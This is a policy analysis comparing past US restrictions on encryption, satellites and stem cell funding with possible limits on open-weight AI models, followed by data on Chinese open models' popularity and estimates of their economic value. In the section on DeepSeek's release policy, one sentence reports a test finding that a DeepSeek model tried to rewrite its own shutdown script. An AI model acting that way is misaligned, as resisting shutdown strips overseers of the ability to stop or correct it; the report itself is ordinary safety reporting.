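The American government has restricted other technologies in which the United States led. It limited exports of encryption software in the 1990s, put commercial satellites under the rules for weapons in 1999, and withheld federal money from much research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001. Each time, opponents predicted that business or scientists would go abroad. The evidence on whether this happened is strongest for stem cells and weakest for satellites.

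### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key is a number, and an eavesdropper can try every possible one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the total, so trying every 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long.

The US government classed encryption products as munitions, so companies usually needed a State Department licence to export them, with exceptions for banking and for mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Inside the United States, anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, describes the main aim as delaying the spread of strong encryption that American intelligence agencies could not read. The study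 found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, which was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 a student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer.

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of some 56-bit software if the manufacturer also planned products with a way to recover the key, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Commerce simplified the system in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system of review before sale and reports afterwards, in which the government could still use licences to control sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

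Industry estimates of the damage from encryption controls varied widely, and most were of sales at risk rather than sales already lost. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993. That year the BSA, the trade group that now defends access to open-weight models, said that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented computer makers, estimated that $3 billion to $6 billion of the industry's encryption sales could be at risk in 2000, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of associated computer systems.

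The National Research Council could not determine the size of the market affected by encryption controls to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer might never invite an American company to bid, or might reject its bid over price without explaining why. It was also unclear how much of a sale to count when a customer turned down a whole office program because its encryption was weak. The study's lowest estimate, a few hundred million dollars a year, was still substantial, but it covered sales the rules might affect rather than sales they had prevented.

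There was better evidence of an effect inside the United States. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in American shops, but the version people could download had to be weak enough to export. Downloading was easier, so the weak version was much more common even among Americans. Other companies avoided the expense of supporting two versions by selling the exportable one everywhere.

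Foreign companies also produced more encryption products while the controls lasted. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The team found the products by searching the web and trade publications and by posting requests for information to mailing lists.

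This is weak evidence of American losses, because every product counted equally, regardless of how many customers it had. The team did not update its list of American products, so the count cannot show whether foreign companies were catching up. Internet use was growing quickly, so many of the new products would probably have appeared without the controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five authors worked for an American security software company.

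A product on the list was not necessarily a good substitute for an American one, either. The National Research Council had found in 1996 that very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software, the form most businesses wanted. It concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, although they could not stop major powers from developing their own.

The German company Brokat is the clearest example of a foreign competitor that benefited from American export controls on encryption. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers, and won half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls also helped it sell other software. But Brokat filed for insolvency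 in 2001, after the controls had eased and the dot-com boom had ended.

Some American companies placed encryption work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues report that PGP, RSA and Sun Microsystems bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, which let them ship products from countries with looser rules. RSA also announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The rules could also give companies a reason to keep Americans off foreign projects. A large American bank told the National Research Council that if a US citizen worked on its encryption software in England, the software might become subject to American controls.

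These companies hired or financed people who were already abroad, and neither study counted American engineers who emigrated. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that this was "not a case of the technology slipping away from the United States", because other countries already had the expertise.

The case most like open weights involved free software. Developers distributed Kerberos, an American program for checking users' identities, as source code over the internet. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites removed the encryption code before distributing the program. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote code to restore it. In January 2000, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) was still explaining to American developers how the rules affected their work on open-source encryption.

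### Satellites after 1999

Congress tightened export rules on commercial satellites after two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets. Critics said the companies had given China information it could use to improve its missiles. In March 1999, communications satellites moved from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list. Manufacturers then needed State Department approval to sell a satellite abroad, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer.

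American manufacturers warned that they would lose customers to Europe, and their market share did fall. The Economist reported in 2008, citing the trade publication The Space Review, that they had averaged 83% of the commercial market before the change and 50% since. In 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, estimated that they lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009. A reform became law in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The ban on exporting them to China remained.

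Analysts disagree about how much of the fall the rule caused. Demand for satellites dropped when the telecommunications boom ended around 2001. European manufacturers had been merging and improving, and a weak euro made their products cheaper in the rule's first years. A share as high as 83% might have fallen anyway. The market is also small. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, moving two orders from America to Europe lowers the American share by ten percentage points. Any estimate of lost revenue depends on a guess about the share American companies would have kept without the rule.

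The best evidence that the rule mattered is that European manufacturers designed a product to avoid it. The company now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without US approval. China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. Customers had little reason to want a satellite without those parts except to escape the American rule. However, such satellites account for only part of the fall in market share, and nobody has a reliable estimate for the rest.

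The evidence that satellite export controls hurt American sales is clearer than the evidence that they moved American work abroad. Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, and Loral continued to build satellites in California. Moving a satellite factory abroad is expensive, and the export rules would still have covered the American technology inside it.

### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

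Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998, by a method that destroyed the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing stocks of cells. The policy did not make any research illegal, and scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money. But the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities, and laboratories that combined federal money with other funding had to keep the two sets of work physically separate.

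The president had said that more than 60 stem cell lines would qualify, but five years later only 21 did, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006). Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients.

Opponents of President Bush's stem cell policy expected scientists to leave the United States. The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, who moved from the University of California, San Francisco, to Britain in 2001. He decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and blamed political uncertainty that threatened his research.

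In *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), Levine reported that the stem cell scientists he surveyed were significantly more likely than biomedical researchers in less controversial fields to have had a job offer in the previous year. The difference was especially large for offers from abroad, and the offers tended to come from countries and states with permissive policies, according to extracts in the California Stem Cell Report (2006). But the scientists reported too few foreign offers "to draw firm conclusions", according to a passage from the article quoted in BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* Data on job offers also don't show how many scientists moved, and scientists in an exciting new field might have received more offers under any policy.

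Many of the offers came from California, where voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. Critics quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush* said the state would probably have led the field anyway. The addresses on scientists' papers suggest that policy changes only slightly affected where scientists moved, and that the research shifted mainly towards supportive American states.

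*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred. But among American researchers, China, which is of particular interest for AI, appealed mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora. A permissive policy alone was apparently not enough to attract the others.

Research output is easier to measure than migration. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited 16 important pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, as a sign of who was building on the work. It compared these counts with citations to 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field had also taken off in 1998, with much of the early work in the United States, but the policy did not affect it.

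American follow-on research, measured by citations, was 35% to 40% below the level the comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall was in 2001–2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at leading universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could raise other money. Work with foreign partners was also less affected than purely American work.

The comparison is good evidence that the policy had an effect, because a general change in world science would have appeared in both fields. But scientists sometimes cite a paper without building on it, and the method misses research that started from something entirely new.

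*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) is more reassuring. It counted publications up to 2010 and found that the restrictions had no significant effect on total American output. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 34% in RNA interference and 29% in other stem cell research over a similar period.

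The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early American lag. Of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells they counted by 2010, only 42 appeared in the five years after the 1998 discovery, so a sharp early fall would hardly change the total. The policy probably set American science back a few years in a young field but did little lasting damage to the amount of research.

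State funding helped the recovery. States provided $250 million for the field in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, while Furman and colleagues report federal spending of $88 million in the 2008 fiscal year. American scientists also found partners in countries with looser rules. Almost 30% of their papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, and they worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. The ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5.

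Countries that restricted the research itself did much worse. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, Italy and Japan, and note that such countries typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Together they contributed to 11% of papers on these cells, compared with 28% in other stem cell research and 25% in RNA interference. Classifying the countries took some judgement, and public attitudes, as well as the law, may have discouraged scientists. Still, the large gap suggests that prohibiting research does far more damage than refusing to fund it.

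When a temporary ban interrupted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research again in 2010, researchers surveyed 370 scientists. According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 were delaying plans for such research and 34 were shifting away from it. Scientists can therefore abandon restricted research without leaving the country, and a count of emigrants would miss them.

### How the three cases compare with open weights

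The table compares the three cases with a release restriction on the most capable open-weight models.

| | Encryption | Satellites | Stem cells | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign substitutes | Many specialised products, but few general-purpose programs | Comparable European satellites | Active laboratories in Britain, Israel, Singapore and elsewhere | Strong Chinese models |
| Ease of moving work | Easy, since a few programmers could do it anywhere | Hard, because of factories and controls on American technology | Possible for one laboratory, but changing funder was often easier | Easy for researchers and files, harder for large computing clusters |
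| What the rule covered | Foreign sales, and code posted online | Foreign sales and technical help | Federal funding | Publication, at home and abroad |
| Cost of leading work | Low | High | Moderate, and mostly public money | Very high for the largest models |

#### Foreign substitutes

The rules on encryption and satellites hurt American companies most where customers could get an equally good product elsewhere. This applies strongly to open weights, because many likely users of a withheld American model could choose Kimi or Qwen instead.

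When an airline or broadcaster orders a satellite from Europe, an American manufacturer loses a contract that can be worth more than $100 million. Under restrictions, an open-weight developer would mainly lose users and influence, along with any income from hosting or support, so the fall in satellite sales is not a basis for estimating its losses in dollars.

#### Publication, sale and funding

The recovery in stem cell research is poor evidence that open-weight developers would adapt to a ban. Scientists could replace federal grants with money from California or a private donor. Reflection and Nvidia already rely on private money, and other funding would not make it legal to publish a banned model. Countries that restricted the research itself are a closer comparison, though a ban on publishing weights would still let a company train a model and sell access to it. Such a ban would probably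 reduce open releases much more than AI research as a whole.

Netscape could sell a browser with strong encryption in American shops while offering a weaker one for download. Open-weight developers would not have that option, so an export control on open weights would deprive American users too. The evidence that export rules weakened products inside the United States therefore applies even more strongly to open weights.

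The three cases are less informative about mandatory testing, because a model that passed could be released to everyone, but the effect of unpredictable decisions is still relevant. Encryption companies told the National Research Council that officials could refuse a licence without giving a reason, and some avoided anything near the limit of what officials might accept. Meta gave a similar explanation for withholding models from Europe. A test with published standards and a deadline would avoid much of this problem, but a licence that depended on secret judgements would recreate it.

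#### Moving the work abroad

Encryption shows that companies can easily do work in another country when it needs little equipment. One programmer could restore the code that American websites had removed from Kerberos. The National Research Council warned that foreign competitors were more likely to emerge in software than in manufacturing, because software needs less capital.

A small open model is not very different from encryption software, since a modest team can train one with rented chips. The largest models are more like satellites, because few countries can supply the chips and money they require. A limit on the most dangerous models would affect this frontier development, which probably could not leave the United States as easily as the encryption cases suggest. High costs make moving harder, but an AI developer could still do it because, unlike a satellite manufacturer, it can rent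 the facilities it needs remotely. A laboratory in London, for example, can rent computing power from a data centre in Texas.

The same costs would make a lost position harder to recover. Stem cell scientists needed only grants and cells to resume their work, yet the worst of the shortfall lasted about three years. AI develops faster than that. Kimi K3 came only 18 months after DeepSeek's much smaller R1. A pause as long as the one in stem cell research could therefore leave an American open-weight developer several generations behind, even though the stem cell pause had no visible effect on scientific papers over a decade.

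#### Forecasts of losses

The encryption forecasts are a good reason to be sceptical of precise claims about open weights. They were often totals of all the revenue that a rule might affect, which is a poor guide to how much would be lost. The prediction in July 2026 that hundreds of companies would collapse has a similar weakness. The losses from encryption controls could still have been large, however. The National Research Council was uncertain about their size but recommended relaxing the controls anyway.

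None of the three cases is a test of restricting the use of Chinese models. Americans could import foreign encryption freely, and the satellite rules governed what American companies sold abroad. A ban on hosting Kimi would instead take a foreign product away from American buyers.

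## Why Chinese open models are widely used

Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models that people download, modify and run. They took the lead in 2024 and 2025, when no American law stopped developers from publishing weights, so release restrictions cannot have caused their lead. A better explanation is that the leading American developers chose to sell access to their best models, while Chinese developers published good models in many sizes.

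### Who uses whose models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, until March 2026. Their research supports the ATOM Project's campaign for American open models, which gives them a reason to draw attention to China's lead. However, anyone can look up Hugging Face's current download counts. The marketplace OpenRouter has newer figures, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers the models that scientists use in their papers.

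| Measure | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads from Hugging Face by March 2026 | 1.15 billion | American 723 million, European 163 million |
| New modified versions on Hugging Face, February 2026 | 70% | American about 26%, European 4% |
| Open-weight models' tokens on OpenRouter, 2026 | 83% | 17%, including smaller Chinese developers |
| All models' tokens on OpenRouter, 16–22 November 2026 | At least 53% | American at least 9% |
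| Open-weight choices in papers that used one model family | 60.5% | 39.5% |

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so a company whose software fetches the same model every night for a test adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user. Small models are the most convenient for such tests, and models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have about 208 million downloads, far fewer than American models. The count can also understate use, because a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds only one download. It does not show which country the users are in.

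Modified versions are a better sign of what developers build on, because making one takes some work. Lambert and Brand counted a version if its maker had named the original model and it had more than five downloads. Their count excludes versions that companies keep private, and it gives a student's experiment the same weight as the model behind a popular product.

OpenRouter measures use more directly, but its token counts give a lot of weight to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. An agent repeatedly sends the same instructions and files to a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's annual study, the average agent request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for requests that seemed to come from people. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that agents sent 79% of all tokens by November,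 up from 19% a year earlier. But they accounted for only 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

OpenRouter's data exclude private use of open weights and the many customers who buy closed models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than most businesses do.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in November that Chinese models had led for 30 straight weeks, but that comparison covers only the nine most-used models. Those nine processed about 130 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, and one DeepSeek model processed half of the 130 trillion.

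American models do better when measured by spending. Writing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to the Chinese state media article *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). Chinese models can therefore process most of the text while American developers keep many of the higher-paying customers.

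The figures for research papers are easier to interpret, because a scientist who uses only one family of models has chosen it deliberately. Among papers that used a single family, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's open-weight Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's gpt-oss. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese researchers use Chinese open models at similar rates, so the demand does not come only from China.

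A survey of a representative sample of American companies could cover private use, although some companies would not know which model was in a product they had bought. Without such a survey, researchers must rely on what companies disclose. Jin and colleagues found that American companies' research papers mention both Chinese and American models, with a modest preference for American ones. American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek.

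Jin and colleagues suggest that legal review and procurement rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models in patents, which would make patents a poor guide to use. Publication delays probably also reduce the number of mentions. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, so most applications from after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 stayed secret until at least July 2026.

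### China's rise and the dates of American rules

| Date | Chinese open models | American rules on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5, and developers start to move from Llama | NTIA recommends no restrictions, and California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 overtakes the best American open model in blind comparisons by users | No general limit |
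| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | A federal export rule covers some closed weights but exempts published ones |
| July 2025 | Chinese models overtake American ones in total downloads | The Trump administration endorses open models |
| January 2026 | Chinese models reach 73% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, up from 3% 14 months earlier | California's SB 53 takes effect, and developers can still publish |

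The export rule of January 2025 came closest to a general restriction, but it deliberately excluded published weights. According to the rule, the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes.

Fear of regulation does not seem to have been the main cause of Llama's decline, though proposals that never became law might have worried developers. Meta's open models did best while California's legislators were debating SB 1047, when that worry should have been greatest. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, during the debate, and Llama's share of new modified versions peaked at 44% in August, the month the legislators passed the bill. Llama declined after the veto. In January 2025 it had 37.4% of the tokens that Lambert and Brand could count on OpenRouter, and by August it had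 dropped out of the ten most-used open models. Meta should have withheld its next model if fear of regulation were the main cause, but it published Llama 4 in April 2025, and few users wanted it.

Release restrictions did not cause the American shortfall, but they could make it worse by forcing American developers to stop publishing models that people use. The loss might be greatest among fairly large models, where some American releases have been very popular. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many six months after release, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 19 times as many after two weeks. These multiples exaggerate the two models' popularity because there were few others of similar size, but they still show that users will choose an American open model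 if it suits them.

### Why American developers publish less

When DeepSeek overtook the best American open model in December 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had stronger models than DeepSeek's, but they sold them only as services instead of publishing them. Lambert and Brand point out that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one available.

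Companies that sell access to their models have a reason to keep the weights private. Meta could release its weights because it earns its money from advertising, but its mixed plans for Muse Spark show that it has become less predictable. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* considers the possibility that Meta will keep more of its future frontier models closed, and quotes a safety finding that one model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. A company can withhold a model on safety grounds even if no law requires it.

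Fear of distillation is a weaker explanation, because rivals can also distil closed models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that others had tried to copy its closed Claude models on an industrial scale. In response, it made the models' reasoning harder to extract, for example by stopping users from altering the history of a conversation. A developer could not enforce such limits on people who had its weights, so fear of distillation is a good reason to keep a new model closed, but not to withhold an old one if Chinese developers have already published something better.

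### What Chinese developers did differently

Low prices better explain why customers choose open models over closed ones than why they choose Chinese open models over American ones. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input, which costs less to process. The four most-used models in the week to 22 November were all Chinese, and all had "Flash" in their names, a label developers usually give to their faster and cheaper versions.

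But Nemotron and gpt-oss are also free to download. The cost of running an open model depends mainly on its size and efficiency. Unless its developer is selling access at a loss, a Chinese model is a better value than an American open one only if it does the same work with less computing, or better work with the same amount. So Chinese developers' advantage over other open developers must come largely from how capable and efficient their models are.

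Chinese developers also gave users more to choose from. Alibaba published more than 100 models in the Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, according to Jin and colleagues. A programmer could test an idea with a Qwen model small enough for a laptop, then move to a larger one without changing much else. DeepSeek concentrated on a few very large models and accounts for 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters. It releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot and Z.ai now release more of their work openly than they used to.

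American chip controls may have encouraged this openness. A company without enough advanced chips to serve many foreign customers itself can still win users by letting other hosts run its models. Jin and colleagues looked for a related effect among programmers by counting forks, or copies of a software project made in order to change it, around major American policy events such as new chip controls. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project among Chinese developers, compared with 0.012 among American developers.

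This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The launch of a popular Chinese model in the same weeks could also have produced this pattern, and executives, not the programmers who copy software, decide whether to publish weights. If the explanation is right, though, American rules did help Chinese open models, through limits on chip sales rather than on the publication of weights.

The Chinese government has also promoted open source, prominently since its 14th Five-Year Plan, and a 2025 policy document called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". Official support probably helped companies feel safe about publishing. But Jin and colleagues found that the Chinese and American governments both had policies in favour of open-source AI before the main chip controls, so encouragement alone cannot explain why China moved ahead. Judging how much state money mattered would require knowing how much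 each laboratory received and what it would have published without it.

### The accusations against Moonshot

The White House has suggested that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by breaking the rules. Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable and said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies. He said it had also used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

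*Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not disclosed its training chips when it published K3's weights. Alibaba and Huawei both ran the finished model on their own chips, but a model can run on chips other than those used to train it. Moonshot is less likely to have relied heavily on Fable 5, because Anthropic had released that model only a few weeks before K3 appeared and had disabled it for 18 days of that time. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers late in training, when developers often refine a model's behaviour with a relatively small amount of data.

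If both accusations are true, they help to explain how Moonshot's K3 caught up so quickly. They do not explain why Chinese open models are popular in general, because Qwen and DeepSeek took the lead long before Fable 5 existed. They would show that Moonshot had an advantage over American start-ups such as Reflection, which could be sued at home if they copied a closed model against its developer's terms. Better enforcement would address that advantage.

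### Signs that Chinese releases may close

Beijing has not decided how open Chinese AI should be. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development in a July 2026 speech, but also for "security and controllability". *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials discussed limiting foreign access with Alibaba and other developers, as well as tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. It adds that American models such as Mythos had increased official concern.

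On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or other online services. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so foreign users could keep the Chinese weights they have. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that developers might need a licence to publish some new weights. China could then restrict releases while the United States did not.

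It is still unclear how broadly the controls would apply. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or essential infrastructure. Few commercial open models would fall into those groups. But DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft also targets top-ranked foundation models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that it would restrict technology for discovering software vulnerabilities. Many capable general models can find vulnerabilities, so a strict official could apply that restriction widely.

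CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* says the draft "signaled a potential shift" in Beijing's approach. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is not stopping the releases but has made clear that it can. Companies' actions since then fit the column better. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by the week after the announcement, and Alibaba published a new Qwen4 model in early December, according to the list of other stories in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

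DeepSeek has adopted limits of its own. Under a policy it published on 3 December, the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The result decides how hard it is to publish the weights:

- A model weaker than the best open-weight model in an area can go through the standard procedure.
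- One that matches or beats the best open model, but not the leading closed ones, needs further risk analysis, measures to reduce the danger and approval from an ethics committee.
- One that matches the leading closed models needs documented evidence that it stays safely below DeepSeek's "red lines".

DeepSeek will test every candidate model without the safety filters its online service uses, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% of tests with them.

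The policy could affect the releases that foreign users most want, because any DeepSeek model that advances the open frontier in one of the four areas will need the committee's approval. But 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management, product and other teams, and doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek also says that it remains committed to open weights, so the policy may delay a few releases without ending them.

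If Beijing or the Chinese laboratories held back their best weights, American restrictions on open releases would push fewer users towards China, because users who lost an American open model would be less likely to find a good Chinese replacement. Those users would also be worse off, with fewer open models of any kind to choose from.

### Separating the effects of rules and prices

The companies known to have switched to Chinese models, such as Lindy, Coinbase and Shopify, mostly did so to save money. Showing that a rule made customers switch would require a case where the rule changed but the price and quality of available models stayed the same.

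Suppose a new law stopped Nvidia from publishing the weights of its next Nemotron model, so Nvidia sold access to it at the price hosts had charged for the previous one. If customers who had run the old model on their own machines then switched to Qwen, while those who had always used a host stayed, the law would be the most likely reason. If both groups switched at the same rate, they probably did so because Qwen had become better or cheaper.

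The order that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 allows a rougher test using existing data. OpenRouter could check where Fable's customers went on 12 June, how many chose Chinese open models over other American closed ones, and how many returned in July. It could compare them with customers of a similar OpenAI model, which the order did not affect. If Fable's customers moved to Chinese models in much larger numbers than the OpenAI customers did, and stayed, that would be good evidence that an American rule can cause lasting losses.

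However, the order cannot have started China's lead on OpenRouter. By 22 November the lead had lasted 30 weeks, so it must have begun by early May, more than a month before Anthropic switched off its models.

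## What open models are worth to the American economy

Companies that replace a closed model with an open one mostly do so to save money. These savings are the easiest part of an open model's value to measure, yet estimates for 2025 range from $350 million to $48 billion worldwide. The high estimates measure what users of closed models could have saved by switching. Only the low estimates resemble the cost of a restriction, because they measure what users of open models would have lost without them.

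### How open weights lower prices

A closed model's developer controls its price even when several companies host it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, give the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold at the same price. DeepSeek V3, an open model, had 16 hosts, which had to compete on price. On OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, the average price weighted by use was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones.

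Those averages mix strong and weak models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models with similar benchmark scores and still found the open ones 87% to 90% cheaper. But hosts of the same open model charged quite different prices, partly because some were faster, so competition had not pushed every price down to cost.

It is harder to tell whether open models also make closed ones cheaper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a research survey, argues that open models limit what closed developers can charge even customers who never switch, because those customers could leave. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of most closed models never changed after launch, and that new versions often cost the same as old ones. Competition may have given customers better models at the same price. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's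 Law*, found that the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. This pattern would make sense if open models compete mainly for easier work, although Du attributes the flagship prices to the premium developers charge for models that reason before answering.

Companies can also train an open model on their private records. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) attributes much of the enthusiasm for open models to the control they give companies over their data and the model's behaviour. Falconer works for Confluent, which sells software for managing data. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their estimates, but acknowledge that adapting models and learning from them could be worth more than the savings they measured.

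### Estimates of the total

OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a higher benchmark score. If customers had moved all their use of these models to the open rivals, the average price would have fallen by about 71%. Nagle and Yue applied this to an estimated 2025 world market of $35.1 billion to get their main figure of $24.8 billion in savings.

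American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* cites the $24.8 billion in savings as a potential benefit of open models. Customers had not made these savings, so a restriction would not have taken that money from anyone. Some had good reasons to stay with closed models, since benchmarks do not measure everything a business needs and switching costs money. Others could have saved by choosing a newer, cheaper closed model.

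Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed, assuming that each user would have switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. This estimate is a better guide to what a worldwide loss of open models would have cost in 2025, and the American share would have been smaller. The increase is small because open models accounted for only about 4% of spending and some closed models were also cheap.

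The loss would probably be larger now. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August 2026 on Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many models. If losing open models raised their users' bills by the proportion Nagle and Yue estimate, total spending on the gateway would rise by about 3% to 12%.

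Without cheap rivals, closed developers might also raise their prices, which the estimate doesn't include. A 5% increase in 2025 would have cost their customers about $1.7 billion, more than Nagle and Yue's highest figure for the cost of losing open models.

A 2024 study of open-source software by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou set a precedent for this kind of estimate. According to The Decoder's *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, they calculated that rewriting all widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that used the software had to write its own. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure.

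The two totals differ so much because they are based on different assumptions about what companies would do without free software. In practice, one company would probably rewrite a popular package and sell it to the others, so the true loss would be somewhere in between. Similarly, a company that lost an open model would buy access to another model rather than train its own.

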